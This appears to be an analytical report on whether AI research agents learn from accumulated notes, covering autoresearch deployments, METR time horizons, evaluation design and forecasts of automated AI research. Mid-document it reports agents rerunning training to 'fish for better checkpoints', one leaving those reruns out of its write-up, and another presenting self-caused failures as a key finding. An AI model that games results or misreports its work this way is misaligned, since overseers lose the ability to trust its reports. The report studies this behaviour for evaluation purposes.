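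Copying spreads a wrong note to all fifty agents as quickly as a correct one, and agents that start from the same notes are likely to make the same mistakes. Fifty engineers who learned separately would disagree about some things, and one of them might notice the error.

People gain more from practice over long periods. Mastering Earthborne Rangers can take a person dozens of playthroughs, but when Epoch AI extended the agents' runs from 10 games to 18, the extra games made little difference. Epoch AI stopped doing the longer runs in September, before it tested Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, so the newest models might keep improving for longer. A human engineer can keep learning about one codebase for years without rereading a growing file of notes before each bug, and takes much of that skill to the next job.

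Unlike a person, an agent can also improve by having its model replaced. Its owner will probably switch to a better model within a year, and the new model may start out performing better than the old one did after months of practice. It will still lack the information that the invoice exporter comes from a template unless it receives the note and interprets it correctly.

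## What long-running research agents have shown in practice

The evidence so far comes mostly from tests, where someone chose the tasks and knew how to score them. In real research, an agent works on whatever the team needs next, and a failed experiment can waste a day of computing. Several organisations have now run agents this way for weeks and published accounts of it. The accounts give many totals, such as experiments run or theorems proved, but few compare the agents' later work with their earlier work.

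### The autoresearch loop

Much of this work builds on autoresearch, a 630-line Python script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model edits the code that trains a small model. The script runs the training for five minutes on one GPU (the type of processor that does most AI training), and a fixed test scores the result. The script keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise. The language model then proposes another edit.

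The script discards every edit that fails, so the score, like the best-so-far curves in *EdgeBench*, can only go up, whether or not the agent learns. Learning has to be measured another way, such as by counting how many experiments the agent needs for each improvement.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Amazon's book-recommendation team ran more than 220 such experiments on two systems over twelve weeks (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *AutoResearch at Production Scale*). The first system turns each book into a list of numbers, so that books the same customers buy end up close together. Each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The second sorts books into nested clusters, and each experiment on it took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second.

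On the expensive system, three agents share the work, and one round goes as follows:

1. The Researcher, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the task description, the best training script so far and summaries of recent experiments, then writes a complete new script.
2. The Code Fixer, built on Claude Opus 4.6, corrects errors that would waste the run, such as training on only one of eight GPUs.
3. The system trains the model, and a test that the agents can't edit measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books.
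4. If the score beats the old best by a set margin, the new script replaces the old one.
5. If the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments, the Criticizer, also built on Opus, writes a few sentences suggesting a different direction.
6. The system adds the score and a summary to a text file called program.md, and the next round begins.

The file is the agents' long-term memory. Karpathy's script already had such a file, but the Amazon team moved it to storage that outlasts a single job, so each of the six runs on the expensive system started with the findings of the earlier ones. On the cheap system, a single agent did the experiments, and a person updated the file between runs with known results and settings to avoid.

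The agents' best script beat a version of the expensive system that engineers had spent four weeks on. The script scored 6.90% on its best evaluation date and averaged 6.18% over eleven dates, while the engineers' version scored 3.79%. During an unrelated experiment, the Researcher also noticed that about 83% of the catalogue had no list of numbers, and it added a way to produce one from a book's text. Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight engineer-weeks, though their total oddly includes the agents' own wasted runs.

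The published figures don't show whether the agents got better at research over the twelve weeks. About 65% of the roughly 150 experiments on the cheap system were productive, but this rate isn't broken down by week or by run. The figures also don't include the cost per improvement at any stage.

Scores on the expensive system rose in stages. An agent that could change only settings reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the code reached 4.17%. Adding the Code Fixer raised the score to 5.48%, and adding the Criticizer raised it to 6.90%. However, each stage could also draw on findings from earlier ones. Chandran and colleagues argue that the single agent had stalled at 4.17% and that the added agents made the difference, but they concede that they can't fully rule out the effect of accumulated experiments. They did not run the single agent for the full period, which would have settled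 the question.

On the cheap system, the first of four phases produced almost nine-tenths of the gain. A measure of how similar the books in a cluster are rose from 0.348 to 0.691 in that phase and ended at 0.735. The later phases had more books and extra requirements, which made further gains harder, so the slowdown doesn't show that the agent had stopped learning.

### What the Amazon agents failed to learn

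The agent on the cheap system trained a model for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) at least six times, and each time the model fitted its training data too closely to be useful. The file contained a warning that this would happen and an instruction not to test it again, but the agent reasoned that the circumstances were different this time. In AgingBench's terms, this would be a use error, because the right note had been written and the agent had it.

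The Researcher on the expensive system had a similar problem. It put the same forbidden file operation into its scripts six times in four rounds, before any training had finished. Over the whole project, about five experiments on that system tested ideas already recorded as failures.

Sometimes the agents didn't learn the lesson in the first place. In one run on the cheap system, 11 of 30 experiments failed, one after another, because their batches were too large to process within the test's ten-minute limit. The failures stopped only when a person stepped in. An engineer would probably have noticed the pattern by the third failure.

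The agents also treated starting a 15-hour run as no bigger a decision than starting a half-hour one. On the cheap system, the agent found that it could raise its score by making clusters smaller, until many contained only one book. The team then added two more criteria, and none of the 15 runs met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues think the criteria may conflict in the data itself, in which case no amount of learning would have helped. A person, rather than the agent, concluded that the team should solve the problem outside the model.

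### A learning curve at Meta

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides the comparison over time that the Amazon paper lacks. Its system runs experiments on Meta's large recommendation models, which take days to train. For each model, the system keeps a playbook, a text document that lists the important files, the exact commands, the hardware to request, and "dead ends" (past errors with their causes and fixes). The agent reads the playbook at the start of each session, and the system updates it after each experiment.

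Li and colleagues counted the steps the agent spent recovering from operational failures, such as a crashed job or a wrong software version, in 31 experiments on one model. The count fell from 4.0 per experiment at the start to 1.3 during experiments 5 to 20. At experiment 21, the baseline model changed and needed different hardware and software. The next five experiments all needed repairs, and the count returned to roughly its starting level. It then fell to 0.5 over the last six experiments, five of which needed no repairs. The counts follow the sawtooth pattern that drift should produce.

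If 4.0 is the average for the first four experiments and 1.3 the average for the next sixteen, the count fell by nearly 40% with each doubling of the number of experiments. That is steeper than the learning curve for aircraft, but the count covers only one small part of the work.

Learning is a likely explanation because a type of failure typically appeared in one or two phases, entered the playbook and then disappeared. For instance, after three failed jobs, the playbook recorded that one generation of GPU was unreliable, and the agent requested another from then on. Easier experiments alone would not explain why the recorded errors in particular disappeared.

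Still, there was no stateless version of the system for comparison, and the final figure of 0.5 comes from six experiments, with all three repairs in a single experiment that had a new kind of bug. Li and colleagues also left the debugging of new ideas out of the count, because they reasoned that it depends on the idea and the language model rather than on the playbook. Experience mainly saves people's attention and did not shorten training. They say that an idea that used to take a researcher hours or days of hands-on work now takes minutes, but this compares the system with manual work, not with its own early experiments.

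Written warnings worked at Meta, but the agent at Amazon ignored one. One possible reason for the difference is that a job on faulty hardware fails whatever the experiment is about, leaving little room for argument. Whether 100 epochs is too many depends on the data and the model, so an agent can always find a reason to try again.

Sometimes the reason is good. At Meta, six ideas in a row that had helped the old baseline failed on the new one. The agent concluded that the new baseline already captured what those ideas added, so it moved on to ideas designed for the new model.

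### Why useful experiments become rarer

Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) provides the breakdown of the success rate that the Amazon team didn't give. At University College Dublin, they had one agent design an image classifier under an unusual constraint. It ran about a hundred experiments in ten weeks, changing one thing at a time and keeping the changes that helped. The agent wrote each hypothesis and result in a log that it had to read at the start of every session.

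The first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The last column gives the average gain per experiment in each row, including the failures.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (points of accuracy) | Average gain per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 | 3.81 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

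By the last row, the gain per experiment had fallen to about a hundredth of what it was at the start. The first change the agent kept, which added a standard component to each block of the network, accounts for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10.

An agent could get steadily better at choosing experiments and still find fewer improvements, because the easy ones go first and each success sets a higher baseline for the next to beat. The decline here therefore doesn't show that the agent got worse. A tester could separate the agent's learning from the growing difficulty by giving a new agent the best design from experiment 13, without the log, and seeing whether it does worse over the next 29 experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't run that comparison, but they report that the agent's decisions got worse when they temporarily dropped the log's fixed template to save tokens.

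The share of changes the agent kept rose to 38% after it gained access to published research. Its instructions also changed at that point to allow and encourage deeper changes to the code, so the research may not have caused the increase. On the last and largest dataset, the agent kept only 2 of 18 changes. During that run, it called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation on the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this to the keep-or-discard rule, which prevents the agent from returning to an abandoned design or combining two ideas that each failed alone.

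Some of the agent's lessons also stopped being true. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points when the agent moved to a larger model and a dataset with 100 classes. Two other settings also reversed. The agent carried over its old choices and had to relearn each one after a person told it to re-tune. An agent that obeyed every old ban would therefore make mistakes too. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest labelling each finding with the dataset and model size it came from, and retesting the main ones when either changes. The agent could at least have checked whether its circumstances really were different if Amazon's 100-epoch warning had carried such a label.

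Other accounts of autoresearch report only totals. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), for example, describes a loop that searches for models people can interpret. The loop's memory is a table listing each model tried, the idea behind it, and its results. The paper reports that the final experiments generated about 70 million tokens in total, but not whether later ideas took fewer tokens than earlier ones.

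Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the wider field in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Systems can retain useful changes, and in limited settings they get better at making more of them, but existing studies don't establish that this improvement reliably speeds up.

### Verifying 123 libraries

Proving that software is safe looks like an ideal case for a learning curve because the same type of task recurs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on many generated inputs to see whether they crash. A proof covers every possible input up to a set size, while this kind of testing covers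 only a sample. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), the proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. This is evidence that agents can repeat a difficult task many times, but the totals don't show whether later libraries took less effort than earlier ones.

There are reasons to expect the number of tokens spent per library to fall. Compiled programs for one type of processor use the same instructions, so a fact proved about an instruction for one library could be reused for the others. In the Lean library of numerical methods, a single useful theorem cut proving time by more than half. Checking for a fall would require the number of tokens spent on each library, in order and adjusted for the library's size. If agents worked on many libraries at once, there may be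 no clear order.

The human effort needed per task can fall without any learning by the agent, as in *lf-lean*, an earlier Theorem project that translates proofs from one proof language to another. People build a generator once, and it produces a specification of a correct answer for every task of that type, so checking each further task takes no extra human effort. Theorem reports a 350-fold speedup over verifying by hand.

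Suppose the generator takes 100 hours of human work and later tasks take none. The average human time per task is 100 hours after one task, 50 after two and 25 after four. Wright's version of the learning curve uses this average, so it gives a progress ratio of 50%. Crawford's version uses the time for each task, so it shows 100 hours for the first task and zero for the rest. Like any reusable tool, the generator is worth building only if it is used enough times. The agent itself may be no better at the thousandth proof than at the first.

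Two other proof projects also report only totals. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), agents took 11 days to write a complete machine-checked proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per intermediate theorem. To help the agents reuse earlier work, Anthropic kept a plain-language description of each theorem for them to search. But an average over the whole project can't show how much the reuse saved, and later theorems may also have been harder. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that an automated GitHub workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

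### When the work is new

In all of these projects, at least part of the work recurs. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, by contrast, tests whether an agent can invent a training method that is new to it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to start from and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access.

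Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also slowed training. The part that followed the task's rules achieved 15% at equal training time, and that part seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reran nearly identical training and benefited from the luckiest result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing.

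Each agent did a single project, so the test can't show whether a second invention would come more easily than the first, but follow-up runs give some evidence of how much notes could help. Newer models released by the time of the write-up had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the original either, even when Owen and Bye's colleagues at Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. A note from an earlier project is unlikely to be as useful as a description of the answer, so better memory alone would probably not be enough for work like this. That conclusion rests on one invention and a handful of runs, and Owen and Bye note that models a year earlier would have done far worse.

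### Which parts of research repeat

A research project includes some tasks that hardly change from one experiment to the next and others done only once. The evidence that agents improve with experience is strongest for the most repetitive tasks.

| Part of the work | What repeats | Evidence of gains from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up experiments | Almost everything, until the hardware or software changes | Fairly good: operational repairs at Meta fell from 4.0 to 0.5 per experiment |
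| Debugging | Known failures return, but bugs in new code often don't | Fairly good for known failures, weak for new bugs |
| Tuning | The method repeats, but the best settings change with the data and model | Mixed |
| Evaluation | Running the test repeats, but judging whether it is the right test doesn't | None measured |
| Choosing a direction | Very little | None measured |

The set-up result comes from one model at one company, but it fits the savings on ServiceNow, where most of what the agent saved also concerned exact commands and pitfalls. For bugs in new code, the best evidence is still the gain of a few points on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

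The benefit of experience is harder to judge for tuning. The agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* converged faster on average with experience, while those in Dublin and at Amazon sometimes relied too much on an old result and sometimes too little. Knowing which settings to try first probably helps, as long as the agent can detect when that knowledge is out of date.

An agent can save the commands that fetch evaluation scores and compare them with the baseline, and Meta's playbook contains these commands. Nobody has measured how much time this saves. Saved commands would not have helped with the finer clusters at Amazon or the lucky reruns in InnovationEval, because running the test was not the problem in either case.

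The best hint that experience might help agents choose a direction comes from Amazon's Criticizer. After five experiments with little progress on the expensive system, it advised the Researcher to stop adjusting the model and to represent directly which books customers buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments. The Criticizer may have learned from the history of past experiments, which it had read, or it may simply have had a better idea because it is a stronger model. Giving a second Criticizer the same script without the history, and testing both pieces of advice, would help show which explanation is right.

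## What one-shot evaluations miss, and how to correct them

Meta's research agent needed about four operational repairs per experiment at first and 0.5 per experiment by the end. A one-shot evaluation would have measured only the first rate, and so overestimated the repairs needed later by a factor of about eight.

The general argument that one-shot tests understate deployed agents has four premises:

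1. Deployed agents do related tasks one after another.
2. They keep useful state from those tasks, such as notes, scripts or code.
3. The state improves their work on later tasks.
4. Testers erase the state.

If all four are true and the deployment resembles the test in every other way, a deployed agent will do better than its test score. The assumption that the deployment resembles the test is the weakest part of the argument.

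### Do the premises hold?

Much of the work agents do in deployment repeats. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Those sessions presumably share code, hardware and conventions, so much of the set-up recurs. But the researchers are also giving their agents increasingly complex tasks, which probably have less in common with each other than simple ones do.

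It is less certain that agents keep anything useful. By default, the harness discards what an agent learned, and a company may keep that default for privacy reasons. Even with memory on, the agents in Continual-ARC saved little of value until someone told them what to save.

Whether the state helps depends on the task. Keeping a directory cut the cost of a ServiceNow task by 44% but raised the cost of a GitLab task by about 11%. Giving a model relevant examples can also fail to help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of the house style but still crammed too much into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

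Testers erase an agent's state, but the results still reflect some earlier experience. Before its main test, METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness that suits the model, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The owner of a deployed agent might need weeks of use to find the same fixes. The model also keeps everything it learned in training, which may have included many similar tasks.

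### METR's November 2026 update

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its time-horizon test from 170 tasks to 228 because models were outgrowing it, and raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite. Cotra adds that METR had guessed, rather than measured, the human times for most of the longest tasks. The November update adds tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

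In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes some tasks from the earlier suite. One of the shortest is to pick which of several files probably contains a password. One of the longest is to repair a neural network whose embeddings someone has scrambled, which takes a machine-learning engineer roughly eight hours. Rein explains that completion times for random people would mean little, because they don't do this work in real life. METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents.

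Rein concedes that the failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, are also evidence of difficulty, but says that using them well would take more people per task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failures, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In the update, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

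Models did less well where feedback is slow or unclear. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's account of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

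Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which probably explains part of this gap. Learning on the job also depends on feedback, because an agent that never finds out whether an evaluation it designed was useful has no lesson to record in its notes. If METR's staff commented on ten of its designs, the eleventh might be much better, but a one-shot test can't measure that improvement.

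### Work a newcomer could do

METR's agent starts each task with the instructions, the files and tools in the environment, and what its model learned in training, but no notes from other tasks or runs. The human testers are newcomers too, so a 27-hour horizon means the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled newcomer 27 hours.

If maintainers were also 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on tasks this long, a maintainer would finish in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. But a company's agents may have spent weeks in the codebase too, in which case the relevant comparison is between an experienced agent and an experienced person, and the test uses newcomers for both.

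A rough calculation shows how much experience might add to a horizon. In the logistic curve that defines the horizon h, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. If experience multiplies those odds by k at every length, the new horizon is

h′ = h · k^(1/β)

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank's lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 34.2% to 38.8%, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.22. With β = 1, the time horizon grows by the same factor, so a 27-hour horizon becomes 33 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this increase equals about one month of progress. The larger gain on AppWorld, from 42.4% to 56.1%, equals almost three months.

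These figures come from older models on other tasks, so they only give a sense of scale. The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a slight improvement from experience could lengthen a horizon many times over. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

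### When the test overstates ability

A deployed agent may also do worse than it did in testing, because its notes may be stale and real work is usually messier than a test. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

OpenAI published figures on its own research in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The success rate was 79% for checking on training runs but only 25% for writing complex code for inference, the process of running a trained model.

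A horizon of 27 hours with β = 1 would predict about 90% success on three-hour tasks. The 46% success rate already includes the benefit of anything the agents had kept from earlier work, so the conditions inside OpenAI seem to have lowered it far more than experience raised it. But the two figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's agents may not match the model with the 27-hour horizon, and OpenAI may estimate task lengths differently.

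Naam (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam uses a model's scores on other benchmarks to estimate the time horizon it would get on METR's test, then compares that estimate with company data. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. As Naam discusses, the gap at 80% is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, even a perfect agent can't get above 80% at any length. Naam's finding that the estimated horizons are longer is therefore more convincing than the size of the gap.

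Stricter standards account for some of the gap. METR's *Notes* cite a March finding that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. At Epoch AI, the best models met 65% of the criteria for human work, and Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

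Experience may still help, and some of the shortfall may come from the lack of it. A maintainer may reject a patch for breaking an unwritten convention that an agent could have followed if it remembered earlier rejections. If a copy of the agent without memory did even worse on the same work with the same reviewers, both biases would be present.

### When the error matters most

For many purposes, an error equivalent to a month or two of progress is tolerable. The human times are a bigger source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But that error moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so it largely cancels in a comparison of two models, unlike a difference in how fast the models learn.

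A small error also matters when a model is close to a safety threshold. Naam says Anthropic expects to reach one soon, when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the evaluators thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

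Faster progress on benchmarks isn't the same as faster research. But because the estimate is so close to two, the gains from experience that blank-start benchmarks leave out could matter. The omission would hardly affect the ratio, which compares rates of improvement, if every model gained equally from experience. If newer models gain more, as they do at Earthborne Rangers, the benchmarks miss part of the acceleration.

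Comparisons between models can also mislead when only one of them keeps its state. The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra compared the model's ARC-AGI-3 score, from a run that preserved its reasoning, with older models' scores from less favourable conditions.

Here is an invented example with two models that fix bugs in one codebase. All the bugs are equally hard.

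| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first bug | 60% | 50% |
| Success on the tenth bug, with experience | 62% | 70% |
| Success on the tenth bug, stateless twin | 60% | 50% |
| Extra cost per bug of keeping experience | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| Success just after the build system changes, with experience | 59% | 44% |
| Success just after the build system changes, stateless twin | 60% | 50% |

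A scores 10 points higher than B on a one-shot test. If each model improves at its own constant rate from one bug to the next, B draws level on the sixth bug and leads by 8 points on the tenth. A safety rule that required extra safeguards at a score of 65% would not apply to either model based on the one-shot test, but B would cross that threshold on its eighth bug.

Whether B is the better purchase depends on how many bugs the team has and how often its build system changes. Over the first ten bugs, A fixes 6.1 on average and B fixes 6.0, and B's memory costs $13 more. Over a hundred bugs, if both models stay at their tenth-bug level, B fixes about seven more than A for an extra $130, or roughly $18 each, which would be cheap compared with an engineer's time. But if the team changes its build system every few weeks, B will repeatedly do worse than its own twin, and A may be the safer choice.

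### What to report

A developer or evaluator could publish these results for each model:

- The score on the first task, which is the ordinary one-shot score.
- The score on the nth task. The tester should choose n before the first run, to match how long real agents keep their state, and give a few scores in between to show whether the curve is still rising.
- The stateless twin's score on the same tasks, so that readers can work out the gain.
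- The cost of the experience in tokens, money and time. This includes writing and reading notes, as well as any earlier tasks that the agent did only for practice.
- Scores just after a change in the environment and again several tasks later, each with a twin that faces the same change.
- A description of what the agent carried over and who supplied it. Notes that the agent wrote and advice that the evaluator wrote are different kinds of help.

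Rotating the order of the tasks saves some work. With ten bugs and ten orders, the tester can put each bug in each position exactly once, so the first-position and tenth-position averages cover the same ten bugs. The first-position runs also serve as the stateless twin, because the agent has no experience yet. Rotation doesn't work if later tasks build on earlier ones.

### What it costs

Suppose the success rate is near 50% and the tester wants to detect a gain of 20 points. Running each of the ten orders five times gives 50 series and 500 runs. The difference between the first and tenth positions then has a standard error of about 10 points, so a true gain of 20 points would equal two standard errors. If improvement is steady, fitting a straight line through all ten positions would reduce the standard error to about 7 points. Another 100 runs just after a change to the codebase, 50 with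 experience and 50 without, bring the total to 600.

That is for one model in one codebase, whereas METR's standard procedure covers its whole suite in about 1,000 runs. Detecting a 10-point gain from the first and tenth positions alone would take four times as many series. Most evaluators couldn't do this for every kind of task, but they could keep their one-shot suite and add series for the two or three kinds of work most like the planned deployment.

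The slowness and fragility of the series may be a bigger obstacle than money. At an assumed $10 per run, 600 runs cost $6,000, while Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. METR's runs are independent, so in theory they could all finish in about a day, but in practice the procedure takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check for cheating. If a run in a series breaks, or the agent cheats on the third task and saves the trick in its notes, the tester also has to discard every later task in that series.

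Human comparisons would take far longer. Ten 27-hour tasks could take one person up to 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Testers will probably have to measure people's learning on much shorter tasks.

### When a one-shot test is enough

If the real job is a one-off, or the company wipes the agent's memory after every task, the one-shot score already measures the agent as it will be used. It is also the better measure for tracking models over several years, because independent runs are easier to repeat and showing a trend across models doesn't require each model's exact score after practice.

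A model that crosses a safety threshold with no experience has the capability, so the evaluator can stop there. If the model falls just short, it might still cross the threshold by the tenth task, so running a series of tasks is worth the expense.

Agents can also do some ordinary work without practice. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

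## Putting learning into forecasts of automated AI research

Agents that get better with practice should bring automated AI research closer, but how much closer depends on the work as well as the slope of their learning curve. Some research work never repeats, and a change of hardware or method can make earlier practice useless before the agents have improved much.

### A worked example

Say that a fraction s of the time an agent spends on its first research project goes on work that will recur in later ones, such as launching jobs and fixing familiar errors. The rest of the work never gets any faster. If the repeated part follows a learning curve with progress ratio p, the nth project takes this fraction of the first one's time:

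(1 − s) + s · p^(log₂ n)

The exponent, log₂ n, is the number of doublings. With s = 40%, p = 80% and 64 projects before conditions change, there are six doublings, and the repeated part falls to 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26 of its original time. The whole project then takes

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.26 ≈ 0.70

of the original time, which is a 1.4-fold speedup. Even if the repeated work came to take no time at all, the other 60% would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

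The speedup of 1.4 applies only to the sixty-fourth project. Over all 64, the repeated part takes 37% of its original time on average, and the speedup is 1.33. A forecast of a lab's yearly output needs the average.

All of these inputs are assumptions, so it's worth changing them one at a time:

| What changes | Time for the last project, compared with the first | Speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
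| Nothing | 0.70 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| 20% of the work repeats | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 80% of the work repeats | 0.41 | 2.44 | 5 |
| Progress ratio of 90% | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.67 |
| Progress ratio of 70% | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 8 repetitions | 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 1,024 repetitions | 0.64 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

The speedup depends most on the share of work that is repeated. Doubling that share raises the speedup from 1.42 to 2.44, while sixteen times as many repetitions raise it only to 1.56.

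That share is also easy to get wrong because it shrinks with practice. By the sixty-fourth project, repeated work takes up only 15% of the agent's time. A forecaster who measured the share from an experienced agent's logs would use 15% in the formula instead of 40% and conclude that learning hardly matters.

Frequent change lowers the gain further. Meta's research agent had to relearn much of its set-up when the baseline changed at experiment 21. If a similar change occurs after every 20 projects and the agent starts over each time, the average speedup is 1.24. If reading and writing notes adds 5% of the original time to every project, the speedup on the sixty-fourth project falls from 1.42 to 1.32.

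### From faster agents to faster progress

A lab whose agents work 1.4 times as fast won't produce better models 1.4 times as fast, partly because experiments take time to run. If an agent works for an hour and then waits 15 hours for a model to train, cutting its hour to 43 minutes shortens the cycle by about 2%. Preventing failed runs would help much more. If a quarter of runs fail for reasons the agent could have learned to avoid, each usable result takes 21 hours on average, and avoiding those failures brings that down to 16.

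In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the other steps between faster researchers and faster progress. AI capability grows with "effective compute", the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better research improves only the efficiency, so efficiency would have to grow roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast with no extra training compute.

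Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the speedup in efficiency is the square root of the speedup in labour. Doubling the overall pace would then require researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

In the worked example, by the same steps, a 1.42-fold speedup in labour makes efficiency grow 1.19 times as fast, and overall progress goes 10% to 13% faster. If automated AI research were two years away without learning, it would arrive two to three months sooner with learning. This assumes agents do all of the research labour, and the gain would be smaller if people still did much of it.

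The faster pace might not last either. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. A learning curve that has levelled off gives a fixed boost, so its effect on the growth rate should fade as ideas get harder.

### Parallel copies or later runs that learn from earlier ones

A lab can finish a set of experiments quickly by running many copies of an agent at once, but copies that start together can't learn from one another's results. For example, a lab might have 64 experiments that would each take an inexperienced agent 10 hours, with an 80% learning curve across them.

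| Arrangement | Hours until all 64 are done | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all 64 in turn | 239 | 239 |
| Eight agents do eight each and keep separate notes | 53 | 428 |
| Eight agents pool their notes after each round | 34 | 275 |
| Sixty-four agents do one each | 10 | 640 |

Pooling notes between rounds would take only 15% more agent-hours than the single sequence and finish in a seventh of the time if agents learned as much from eight experiments at once as from eight in a row. But agents that start from the same notes will often make the same discovery at the same time. If they all learned exactly the same things, pooling would be no better than keeping separate notes. The true figure is probably between 34 and 53 hours.

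The choice also depends on which resource is scarce. A lab in a race may be willing to pay for 640 agent-hours to get its answers the same day, but its agents will then never get past the first point on the learning curve. If the lab only has enough GPUs for eight experiments at a time, it has to work in rounds anyway, so its agents can learn between rounds with little added delay.

Running experiments one after another has another benefit that the table leaves out. An agent that has seen 32 results can choose a better thirty-third experiment, whereas 64 agents working at once may all test the same bad idea.

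Adding copies also affects a forecast differently from making each copy faster. Cotra compares a tenfold labour speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and argues that hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration", meaning that staff do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Running more copies is closer to hiring. Learning shortens each run, so a forecaster should give more weight to agent-hours saved by learning than to the same number added by running more copies.

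### How two forecasting models treat progress

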